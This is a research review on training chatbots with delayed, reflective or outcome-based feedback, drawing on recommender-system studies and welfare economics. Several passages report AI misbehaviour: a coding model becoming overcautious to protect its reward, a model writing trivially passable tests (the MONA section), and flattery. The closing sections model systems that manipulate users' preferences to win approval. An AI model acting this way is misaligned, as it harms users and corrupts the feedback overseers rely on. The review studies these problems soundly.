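In the shopping tests, the simulator only had to judge whether a listed product met a stated requirement. Predicting how a person will feel about a loan or a break-up is much harder. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback than the people did. If simulated users also forgive bad advice too readily, hindsight training will underestimate the harm it does.

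*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulated users were least realistic as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

Preference training can also make a world model worse. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) began with a model that estimated the risk of a hazard to within 2.4 percentage points. Further training on a truthful judge's comparisons moved 33 to 43 points of probability onto outcomes that never occur in the situations described. Training on the outcomes themselves moved at most 1.4 points. Developers should therefore avoid using a chatbot as its own world model while training it on preferences.

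Researchers who train AI tutors face the same difficulty, because the benefits of good teaching may not appear until a later exam. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) rewarded a tutor when a model predicted that the student would answer correctly on the next turn. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) also simulated its students, but acknowledged that a delayed test is a proper measure of learning.

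*StudentSim* (2026) trained a tutor using a simulator built on data from real students. Experts judged this tutor more accurate and better at guiding students than one trained with an ordinary language model playing the student. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that students learned more. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists the validity of simulators and long-term evaluation among the main gaps.

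### Training on real outcomes

Using past events avoids both the wait and the simulator. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave a model news published up to a certain date and asked it for the probability of a later event. The researchers already knew what had happened, so they could score each forecast at once. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. A forecast of 80 per cent scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 80 per cent, no other forecast scores better on average, so the rule doesn't favour gambles that usually succeed.

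After the model was trained on 5,120 questions, its average squared error on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus fell by 27 per cent. The model also outperformed one seven times its size. Its forecasts had no effect on the events, but advice changes what people do. A developer may learn what happened after a user followed some advice, but not what would have happened otherwise.

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on what users do with the model's work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that users typically respond within an hour and that Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In a test with users, the model's edits survived in their code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

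Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. A chatbot trained on the outcomes of its advice could become overcautious in the same way, since people rarely find out what they missed by not acting.

A real outcome, such as a click, can itself be an impulsive choice. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write advertisements that people click on. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, it raised the click rate by 6.7 per cent. The researchers would have preferred to train on purchases, but these were too rare to give a clear signal. Even a purchase doesn't show that the buyer was glad of it a month later. None of these three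 systems learned from what people themselves said weeks afterwards.

### Which answer deserves the credit?

The longer a developer waits, the more other causes affect the result. Suppose better career advice raises a user's chance of being happy at work a year later from 50 to 52 per cent. To detect this difference reliably, a developer must give each version of the advice to about 10,000 randomly chosen users. Few chatbot answers recur that often, so the developer would have to compare whole styles of advice or versions of the model.

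Jiang and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing advertisements that differed only in their text, with the same picture and target audience. Other methods try to identify the cause within a conversation or task. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message, such as a complaint that they wanted only a yes or no. The method recalculates how probable each word of the answer would have been if the model had been given the complaint beforehand, and attributes the complaint to the words that become less probable. *RELACE* (2026) uses the final outcome to evaluate each action in a long task in a similar way. *CollabLLM* (2025) instead simulates the rest of the conversation and rewards answers that help it go well. None of these methods covers what happens to the user after the conversation or task ends.

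AI judges may also fail to connect an outcome with its cause. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 models buy stock for a simulated food wholesaler over 90 days. Only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. In many runs, customers who received too little ordered less in later weeks. The nine models studied in detail connected the falling orders with their own earlier shortfalls in only 21 per cent of these runs.

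Bansal and colleagues also used the simulation to assign credit. They returned to one morning and ran the rest of the 90 days several times, with the same history and the same later luck, so any difference in profit had to come from the choices made after that morning. A model trained this way kept its commitments to customers more consistently, but its gain in profit could have been due to chance. Developers can't rerun a user's life, so for real advice they would have to rely on randomised comparisons.

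### The case against rewarding later outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, warn that future AI systems trained on later outcomes could learn multi-step strategies for scoring well that people can't recognise as undesirable. They propose rewarding each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, without showing the overseer what actually happened. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. With the new method, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

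Farquhar and colleagues' method is close to the opposite of hindsight simulation, and each method prevents a kind of exploitation that the other allows. They acknowledge that a model could still win approval by making a rater expect too much, and that their method can't prevent flattery in a single answer. They also don't recommend it for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited, because it could stop a model from learning good strategies that people don't understand. For a chatbot that gives advice, raising false hopes is the more pressing risk, so feedback based on outcomes is worth using. The case for relying on foresight is stronger when an agent works alone for days and can influence the evidence people will use to judge it.

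## Does asking people what they want on reflection work better than watching what they choose?

Asking works better for some kinds of content and by some measures. Twitter users said they would rather not see many of the political posts the site's algorithm picked for them. People who received articles they "ideally" wanted to read felt better off, though they enjoyed the articles less. But in most of these studies, people gave their considered judgment within minutes of their impulsive one, and none shows whether people's stated wishes predict what they are glad of weeks later.

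### Four ways to ask

The founder who wanted criticism could choose between candour and praise on Sunday, rate Tuesday's replies again that evening, say on the spot which reply she would ideally want, or answer a follow-up question some days later. Her on-the-spot rating might differ from a later one because she was choosing at a different time, her state had changed or she had learned something. The table shows which of these causes each method addresses.

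| Way of asking | Moment of choice | State | New information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing in advance | Yes, since pleasure and cost both lie ahead | No, one mood may replace another | No |
| Rating after a pause of some hours | Partly, since the pleasure is over but the benefit may still be to come | Often | Rarely |
| Saying what one would ideally want | Only if people can set temptation aside | No | No |
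| Follow-up days later | Yes, if the consequences have arrived | Usually | Yes |

Choosing in advance has the best evidence, because the film and snack experiments used it. The "ideal" question is the easiest to use, since the developer doesn't have to contact anyone twice. A follow-up picks up the widest range of causes but doesn't separate them.

Some ordinary behaviour, such as saving an article for later, also resembles choosing in advance. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions. Participants said that deliberate actions, such as bookmarking a post or following its author, tend to matter more than casual ones for keeping users in the long run.

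### What Twitter users said they wanted

Recommender systems, which choose what each user of a social network or video site sees, have faced this problem for longer than chatbots. In 2012, YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept using the site in the long term.

Watch time can mislead too. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host, who can safely refill an empty salad bowl but may not be helping guests by refilling the crisps.

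People seem to engage with political posts even when, on reflection, they don't want to see them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, chosen mainly for their predicted replies, retweets and other engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

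Across all tweets, participants preferred the algorithm's choices to a chronological list by only 0.06 standard deviations, a poor result against such a simple alternative. Among political tweets, they preferred those from the chronological list by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so what people did and what they said roughly agreed overall but not on politics.

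The survey question should have reduced present bias because it asked about future tweets, when both the thrill and the irritation were still to come. But people answered just after reading, when anyone angered by a tweet was probably still angry.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted, out of the 20 or so collected. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, and contained fewer attacks on political opponents. But nearly all of the reduction came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, and the simulated feed contained fewer tweets from that side.

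This bias was partly avoidable. People could answer only yes, no or indifferent, which left many ties. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided. An earlier audit of Facebook found that stated preferences reduced favouritism towards people's own race or religion. But people may endorse political loyalty even on reflection, in which case asking them won't remove it.

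Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the X (formerly Twitter) feeds of 715 Americans in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed, and compared these with the values the participants said they held. Participants' stated values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

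Replies may explain part of the problem. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to hardly matched at all. People often reply in order to argue, and according to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If replies are the cause, a platform could fix much of the problem by counting different behaviour, without asking users what they want. However, the evidence on replies is thin because the data cover only 961 reactions by 149 people, and few were replies.

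### Recommending what people ideally want to read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders for news articles. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models to predict both answers for ten of the articles, using how likely each person was to read the other 42 now or save them for later. The models were only roughly accurate, with their top choice among the person's own top three at least 55 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a random pick.

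In the main experiment, 6,488 new people were recommended the article they were predicted to want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one. The "ideal" recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the "actual" recommender was more likely to suggest a story about a celebrity paternity scandal. Everyone then read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. The table shows ratings on a seven-point scale for the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders disagreed.

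| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Before making the choice in the first row, people had been told that if they turned down the recommendation, they would get an article drawn at random from the ten. This means that most of those offered their "ideal" article preferred a random one. Yet the ideal article benefited people who hadn't wanted to read it at least as much as those who had.

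The larger gains are hard to interpret. Participants answered everything in one session, before they could have used a finance tip, so their answers about being "better off" were partly predictions. They may also have given the answer that sounded respectable, as they may have on the "ideal" question. Someone who thinks they ought to read about pensions will probably say both that they would ideally do so and that it did them good. This objection applies less to the question of whether people would use the service again, where the ideal recommender led by only 0.18 points.

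Developers may be able to use both approaches. In the first study, when the recommenders picked different articles for a person, the "ideal" article scored 52 out of 100 for actual interest, compared with 57 for the other article, and 65 for ideal interest, compared with 50. A recommender that combined the two scores could give people much of what they say they want with little loss of appeal.

### Inferring value from return visits

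A platform could also avoid asking by watching behaviour over a longer period. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that both gripping and useful content bring people back, but that the pull of gripping content fades sooner. Their model, a Hawkes process, describes events that make further events more likely, as earthquakes do with aftershocks:

visit rate = base rate + sum over past visits of (g × a × e^(−at) + u × b × e^(−bt))

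Here t is the number of days since a past visit. That visit eventually triggers g extra visits through gratification and u through usefulness. The gratification effect fades at rate a, and the usefulness effect fades at a slower rate b. Suppose a gripping session and a useful one each trigger 0.6 extra visits, with a = 1 and b = 0.1.

| When the extra visits happen | After a gripping session | After a useful session |
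|---|---|---|
| First day | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Rest of the first week | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Later | under 0.01 | 0.30 |

A company that counted only next-day returns would think the gripping session was six times as good. OpenAI's daily-return figures for its flattering version of GPT-4o had a similar weakness.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the timing of visits is enough to separate the two effects. In simulations where users followed the model's assumptions, recommending content for its usefulness alone greatly increased the benefit to users. But the model leaves out long-term addiction, so a habit that lasts for months would look like usefulness. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm chatbot left people keener on AI companionship without improving their health, and their return visits would probably count as a success under this model.

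The method also undervalues help that people need only once. Someone who gets a clear answer about a tax form has no reason to come back next week.

### What platforms do with surveys

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already surveyed users about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. They can survey only a small share of users, so they train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers.

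A correlation as low as 0.2 can still be useful, because a feed shows only the top of a long list. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth of posts by predicted answer average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean prediction. People's real answers about those posts would then average 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, about twice the gap that Milli and colleagues found for political tweets. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

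Surveys have an advantage over likes and thumbs-up buttons because the platform picks at random whom to ask. People can still ignore the question, but the most active users no longer supply most of the data. Settings and "see less" buttons lack this advantage, and on most platforms only a few per cent of people use them. People's choice of settings also depends heavily on the default. When Meta let users hide like counts on posts, 0.72 per cent did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. At most one of these figures can be close to the share of people who, on reflection, want the counts hidden.

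Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models predicted whether users would stay, though there is no clear public evidence of this. Experiments with quality scores, which raters or software give to posts, suggest that such benefits take time to appear. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and begun to rise. Facebook removed several quality measures from the ranking for some users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Platforms usually test a change for only one or two weeks before launching it, and a test that short would have favoured the worse content in both cases.

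Some platforms ask users to rate a whole session at the start of the next one. By then the user has had a break from scrolling and may have noticed that the last session cut into their sleep or work. Questions about general wellbeing are much less sensitive to changes in ranking, which typically move the answers by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A platform would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably. Large chatbot companies have enough users to do this, but small ones might not.

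### Asking chatbot users again two days later

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks people about the same chatbot conversation twice. It works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini:

1. A language model checks whether the conversation falls under one of nine topics that often lead to action, such as shopping, travel or homework.
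2. If it does, a pop-up asks the user to rate the answer on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness.
3. The extension watches the user's Gmail for a message on the same topic with much of the same wording, such as a booking confirmation.
4. When it finds one, it shows the original exchange again and asks whether the user would now rate it differently.
5. It also asks for permission to share the browsing history between the two ratings.

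Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

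Random inconsistency should move ratings both ways, so the lopsided counts suggest that people became more critical. But only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not be significant after correcting for testing five qualities. Clarity fell 29 times and never rose, yet its p-value was 0.068, which suggests that the test compared averages for each person. That is the right approach when a few people supply all the ratings, but it means the sample is eight people, not 71 conversations.

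The participants' explanations point to new information more than to present bias. One had relied on ChatGPT when telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Another followed a recipe, found parts of it confusing and got less food than expected. One person said the surveys' repeated questions had made them notice how often the chatbot agreed with them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight bias and a wish to seem thoughtful could have influenced the answers. Asking people whether they would change a rating may also encourage them to change it.

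BITE only collects ratings. It has not been used to train a model, and its designers don't treat either rating as the correct one. Cost need not prevent a developer from going further. At the same rate, collecting 10,000 repeat ratings would take about 1,100 people two weeks. Paying each person $40 to $100, as in this study, would cost roughly $45,000 to $113,000.

The choice of conversations is a harder problem. Homework made up 69 per cent of the recorded conversations, and the extension can't detect what people do offline or on their phones. Someone who took a chatbot's advice about an argument with a partner would rarely receive an email that triggered a second question. The follow-up would therefore miss many of the conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found regret.

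### How the question changes the answer

Platforms have found that small changes in wording affect people's answers. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" They also tend to give fours and fives on five-point scales, so YouTube tried a scale on which four of the five options were positive, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

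Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms can exploit this by trying out wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey partly confirmed what the company already believed. A chatbot developer could likewise find one question that favours a warmer model and another that favours a sterner one, and present either result as what users want on reflection.

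Researchers have also changed people's answers on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make raters judge clips of a driving game in the way that the training software assumes, which is either by the total reward collected or by the quality of the decisions. The researchers tried three methods:

- **Showing raters the relevant score** for each clip brought their choices close to either assumption. It works only if the developer already knows the rewards, which defeats the purpose outside an experiment.
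- **Training raters** to judge in a particular way also worked for both. But when raters had to apply the training to a new game, it failed for one of the assumptions, possibly because the task was too tiring.
- **Changing only the question** had a significant effect for some assumptions in some settings, but not for all.

The third method would be the easiest to try with chatbots. A developer could replace "Which reply do you prefer?" with "Which reply will you be glad you received a month from now?" The experiments are only weak evidence that this would work, because they tested sequences of moves in a game and changing the wording had the least reliable effect. The game also had known rewards, so the researchers could check whether raters were applying them as intended. Nobody has a list of what the founder values, and a new question might change which values she reports as well as how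 far ahead she looks.

Raters also answer differently when they know what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they thought it should have. This could help a developer who wants considered answers, but it could also produce a chatbot that treats other people the way raters think it should and that few raters would want to use themselves.

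### Good intentions and real wishes

Stated wishes might therefore be little more than good intentions. The study of X offers some evidence against this, since people's stated values predicted which accounts they followed and which posts they shared. Answers given only for show should not have matched choices that people made on their own and whose effects they experienced. The match was far from perfect, though, and knowing that someone values caring does little to predict whether they want comfort or criticism on a particular evening.

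People may also fail to seek out a system that serves their stated wishes. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, first measured participants' preferences and then let them pay for a better recommendation algorithm. With an algorithm designed purely to serve their preferences, participants chose options with a higher expected value. They were willing to pay something for it, but only 15 cents more for each extra dollar of estimated gain. If few people choose a "candid" setting, its developer can't conclude that the rest are better off without it.

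## Should the present self's judgment or the later self's count?

Asking people at different times can reveal that their judgments conflict, but not which one a developer should follow. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding, and they disagree about cases like the following one.

A novelist asks a chatbot to be frank about her manuscript from now on. A week later, a literary agent rejects it, and when she asks the chatbot about the book, she wants comfort. The chatbot comforts her, and the following month she is glad it did.

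Suppose the comforting reply is worth 3 units to her tonight and nothing later. The candid reply is worth −1 unit tonight and 5 later, because it would help her revise the book. Her β is 0.75, the average for non-monetary rewards.

| When she judges | Comfort | Candour |
|---|---|---|
| Last week | 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 | 0.75 × (−1 + 5) = 3 |
| Tonight | 3 | −1 + 0.75 × 5 = 2.75 |
| At any time, without present bias | 3 | 4 |

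### Removing present bias

In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) argue for the last row. They judge a person's welfare by "long-run utility", which keeps all of the person's preferences but sets β to 1. This ranks the options as the novelist herself did a week ago, when all the costs and benefits were still in the future. Kleinberg and colleagues also side with the forward-looking self in their model of moreish content.

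O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that economists have no agreed criterion for judging welfare, and advise them to check whether their conclusions hold under more than one. The main alternative to long-run utility is the Pareto criterion, which counts a change as an improvement only if it makes at least one of a person's successive selves better off and none worse off. The two criteria often lead to the same conclusions, which is partly why they expect long-run utility to prove the best single criterion.

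Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, describe the complaint that judging by the earliest self's preferences is unfair to the later ones. But they also prove that this criterion agrees with a Pareto criterion once a person has enough selves, sometimes as few as three. The two criteria don't agree about the novelist's evening, because switching from comfort to candour makes tonight's self worse off by 0.25.

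This can happen if the novelist faces the same choice every evening and each candid reply benefits her the next day. If the chatbot is always candid instead of always comforting, she loses 0.25 on the current evening but gains 0.75 × (4 − 3) = 0.75 for every evening still to come. On the last evening, no future gains remain, but she receives the 5 units from the previous evening's candid reply. With two or more evenings, each of her selves therefore prefers constant candour. This makes the long-run criterion easier to defend for a chatbot's standing settings than for its reply on one bad night.

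Under this criterion, the novelist's gladness next month matters only as evidence of how much each reply is worth to her. If candour would have brought her less than 4 units later, comfort was the better reply, and she asked for candour last week because she expected too much from it. If candour would have brought her 5, it was the better reply, even though she is glad she received comfort.

### Following only the choices that agree

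Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, do not pick between the novelist's two choices. Under their rule, comfort is better than candour only if she never chooses candour when she could have comfort. Since she chose candour last week and comfort tonight, the rule ranks neither above the other. It ranks both above an evasive reply, provided she would never choose one.

When a person chooses one thing a week ahead and another when the time comes, her choices alone can't show which judgment should count. Some people would trust the earlier choice because she made it at a distance from temptation. Others would trust the later one because people overthink a pleasure from afar and appreciate it properly only when it is in front of them. Both views fit her behaviour equally well, which is an example of the general limits on inferring values from choices.

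A developer might try to remove the conflict between a rater's earlier and later choices by treating "comfort chosen last week" and "comfort chosen tonight" as different goods. Bernheim and Rangel object that when someone else decides for her, the goods become "comfort chosen by the developer" and "candour chosen by the developer". She has never chosen between those, so the developer could not use her choices as a guide.

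Bernheim and Rangel treat a state such as hunger, but not the time of choosing, as part of what a person experiences. By the same reasoning, the novelist's sadness makes comfort after a rejection a different good from comfort on an ordinary day. If she had only ordinary days in mind when she made her request last week, her two choices never conflicted, and the chatbot was right to comfort her. They conflict only if she meant the request to apply even after a rejection. A developer could often find this out by asking users which situations an instruction covers.

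The rule never ranks options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. It also never overrules a choice that the person applying the rule has accepted as relevant, and no other rule with this property settles more comparisons.

However, this rule may settle very few comparisons when benefits take a long time to arrive. For quasi-hyperbolic discounters, Bernheim and Rangel prove that one option ranks above another only if it is still better after its benefits are multiplied by β once for every period of delay. For the user who was thinking of lending his brother money, the agreeable answer is worth 2 now, and the candid one is worth 1 now and 2 later. If a period is a day, β is 0.95 and there is no other discounting, he now values the candid answer at 2.9. But the rule ranks it higher only if its later benefit arrives within 13 days, because 1 + 2 × 0.95^14 is less than 2.

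This is because the rule covers every possible sequence of decisions. In some of them, the rater foresees that his later selves would give up the benefit for small immediate pleasures, so he chooses the agreeable answer at the start.

Bernheim and Rangel allow people to exclude some choices, such as those made in confusion, and show that some exclusions support the long-run criterion. But a developer who excludes the novelist's choice tonight would favour candour, and one who excludes last week's would favour comfort. Her gladness next month isn't a choice, so it would be relevant only if it led her to ask for comfort after another rejection.

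### Is there a rational self underneath?

Setting β to 1 is an example of what economists call preference purification. They treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without them, and judge welfare by that choice. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists describe the shell's biases in detail but don't explain how the agent inside forms its preferences.

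Infante and colleagues discuss Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment. They accept that being hungry today is a poor reason to choose a different snack for next week, but recognising this inconsistency doesn't establish whether an apple or a Mars bar is the rational choice. Similarly, either valuation could be the mistaken one in another experiment they cite, where students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while others who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12.

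Infante and colleagues also imagine a man called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and knows every published fact. In all other respects he is like Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to choose cream cake when a cafeteria displays it prominently. They ask whether SuperReasoner would be immune to the display. If a cake looks more tempting at the front of the counter, SuperReasoner can want it more without making an error in reasoning.

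The novelist may not be making an error either. She can know that she is upset, that the book has flaws and that frank criticism would help her fix them, and still want comfort tonight. More self-control would help her keep to last week's plan, but it wouldn't show that the plan was right.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two companies supply identical electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because anyone can compare the prices without knowing what the customer thinks. Chatbots sometimes give similarly mistaken advice, such as recommending a television without 8K resolution to a customer who needs it. A later judgment deserves priority in these cases because it rests on a fact, but no comparable fact settles a choice between comfort and candour.

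*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a version of purification that doesn't assume an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist could then ask which coherent preferences best fit a person's attitudes, without assuming that a hidden process produces them. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but coherence alone doesn't help the novelist choose, because she would be equally coherent whether she always wanted candour after a rejection or always wanted comfort.

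### What would a fully informed self want?

Philosophers have tried to settle such conflicts by imagining a better judge. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to want in their actual situation. His example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

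The informed self advises the ordinary one. She could recommend comfort to the novelist without needing it herself, because she would know how much the rejection hurts. She would also know whether candour would improve the book. None of the novelist's actual selves knows both. Last week the novelist hadn't felt the rejection, tonight she can't see how the revisions would turn out, and next month she still won't know what a candid reply would have done for her.

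David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have all the experience such an adviser needs. Some lives can be fully known only by living them, and in some, such as life in a closed religious community, not knowing about the alternatives is part of the experience. If the adviser tried out possible lives one after another, the early ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she might have no settled view of them. Sobel also worried that she might see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that such a limited life wasn't worth living.

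Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person's character affects how they respond to information. Appreciating very different lives takes different characters, which one person can't combine. Even someone who managed to combine them would have changed so much that the original person could reasonably ask why the changed person's opinion should matter.

Both objections are strongest when the adviser has to compare whole lives. To compare two replies, she would need to know only how the next few months would go after each. A developer could approximate this by showing the novelist realistic accounts of both, much as hindsight simulation does with purchases. But Rosati's point about character still applies. The novelist may respond to the accounts differently on a calm morning than just after a rejection, and full information doesn't determine which version of the novelist should be the adviser.

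### How the later self can be wrong

People often understand the consequences of an experience better as time passes, but they also forget how it felt. In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this for 60 seconds and then for 30 more as the water warmed slightly. Asked which trial to repeat, about two-thirds chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. They seem to have remembered the milder ending better than the total pain.

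A novelist who has forgotten how much the rejection hurt will tend to think she could have coped with candour. Our novelist is glad of the comfort despite this tendency, which makes her later judgment a little more credible.

Adaptation is a more worrying explanation, because people tend to grow to approve of whatever happened. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that after a choice, people often value the option they took more and the one they rejected less. The effect is strongest when they were unsure before choosing, and close calls are where present bias changes people's decisions. The novelist might have been equally glad if the chatbot had been candid. Her approval would then show only that she can accept either reply, not which was better.

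The question can also affect the answer. Infante and colleagues describe "focusing illusions", in which people judging their whole lives give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. If a developer asks the novelist whether she is glad that the chatbot comforted her, she will probably think about the comfort and not about the chapter she never revised.

Giving every self a vote doesn't avoid these errors, because the novelist's self tonight could be outvoted by thousands of later selves who may all share the same faulty memory.

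### When the AI system shapes the judge

The novelist's later judgment depends on her memory and circumstances, and if she talks to the chatbot every day for a month, it may also depend on the chatbot. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so repeated requests don't prove an independent preference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chatbots tend to sway people more the longer people have used them and the more personal the conversations are, and training on user feedback could strengthen this influence.

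*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a mathematical framework for choosing between the present and later self's judgment. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a system's action changes the state of the world and earns a reward from a fixed formula. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward formula, and the system's actions can change that state. The developer therefore has to decide which version of the person should score each action.

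In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would now rate each showing at −100. After the first, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and would rate each one at 100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, the totals over three days are as follows.

| Who scores the three days | Conspiracy theories every day | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
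| Bob as he is each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 |

A system trained to maximise Bob's final approval will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even if it has only one day, because Bob judges that day after the system has changed him. Scoring each day as Bob experiences it only delays the problem, since influencing him yields a higher total score from the third day onwards.

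Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where a person can change once and never change back. If the change permanently raises the average approval a system can get, influencing the person is the best strategy over a long enough period. For example, if making a user easier to please loses 100 units of approval once and then gains 1 unit a day, the total gain exceeds the loss after 100 days.

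They compare ordinary training on human feedback to the last row of the table, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A flattering or authoritative answer can change the rater's mind before the rating. Waiting longer to ask for a rating can expose a false claim about a television, but it also gives a chatbot more time to change what a person cares about. If the novelist gives a high rating next month, we can't tell from the rating whether she is glad because the comfort helped her start writing again or because a month of conversations convinced her that criticism is for lesser writers.

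### Can the earlier self be the judge instead?

Trusting only the person's original preferences seems to remove the incentive to manipulate them, but it can entrench harmful ones. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie, who at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage these patterns even if he would later have come to question them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the system will try to keep him one. Asking him again every month wouldn't help, because he would keep giving the same answer.

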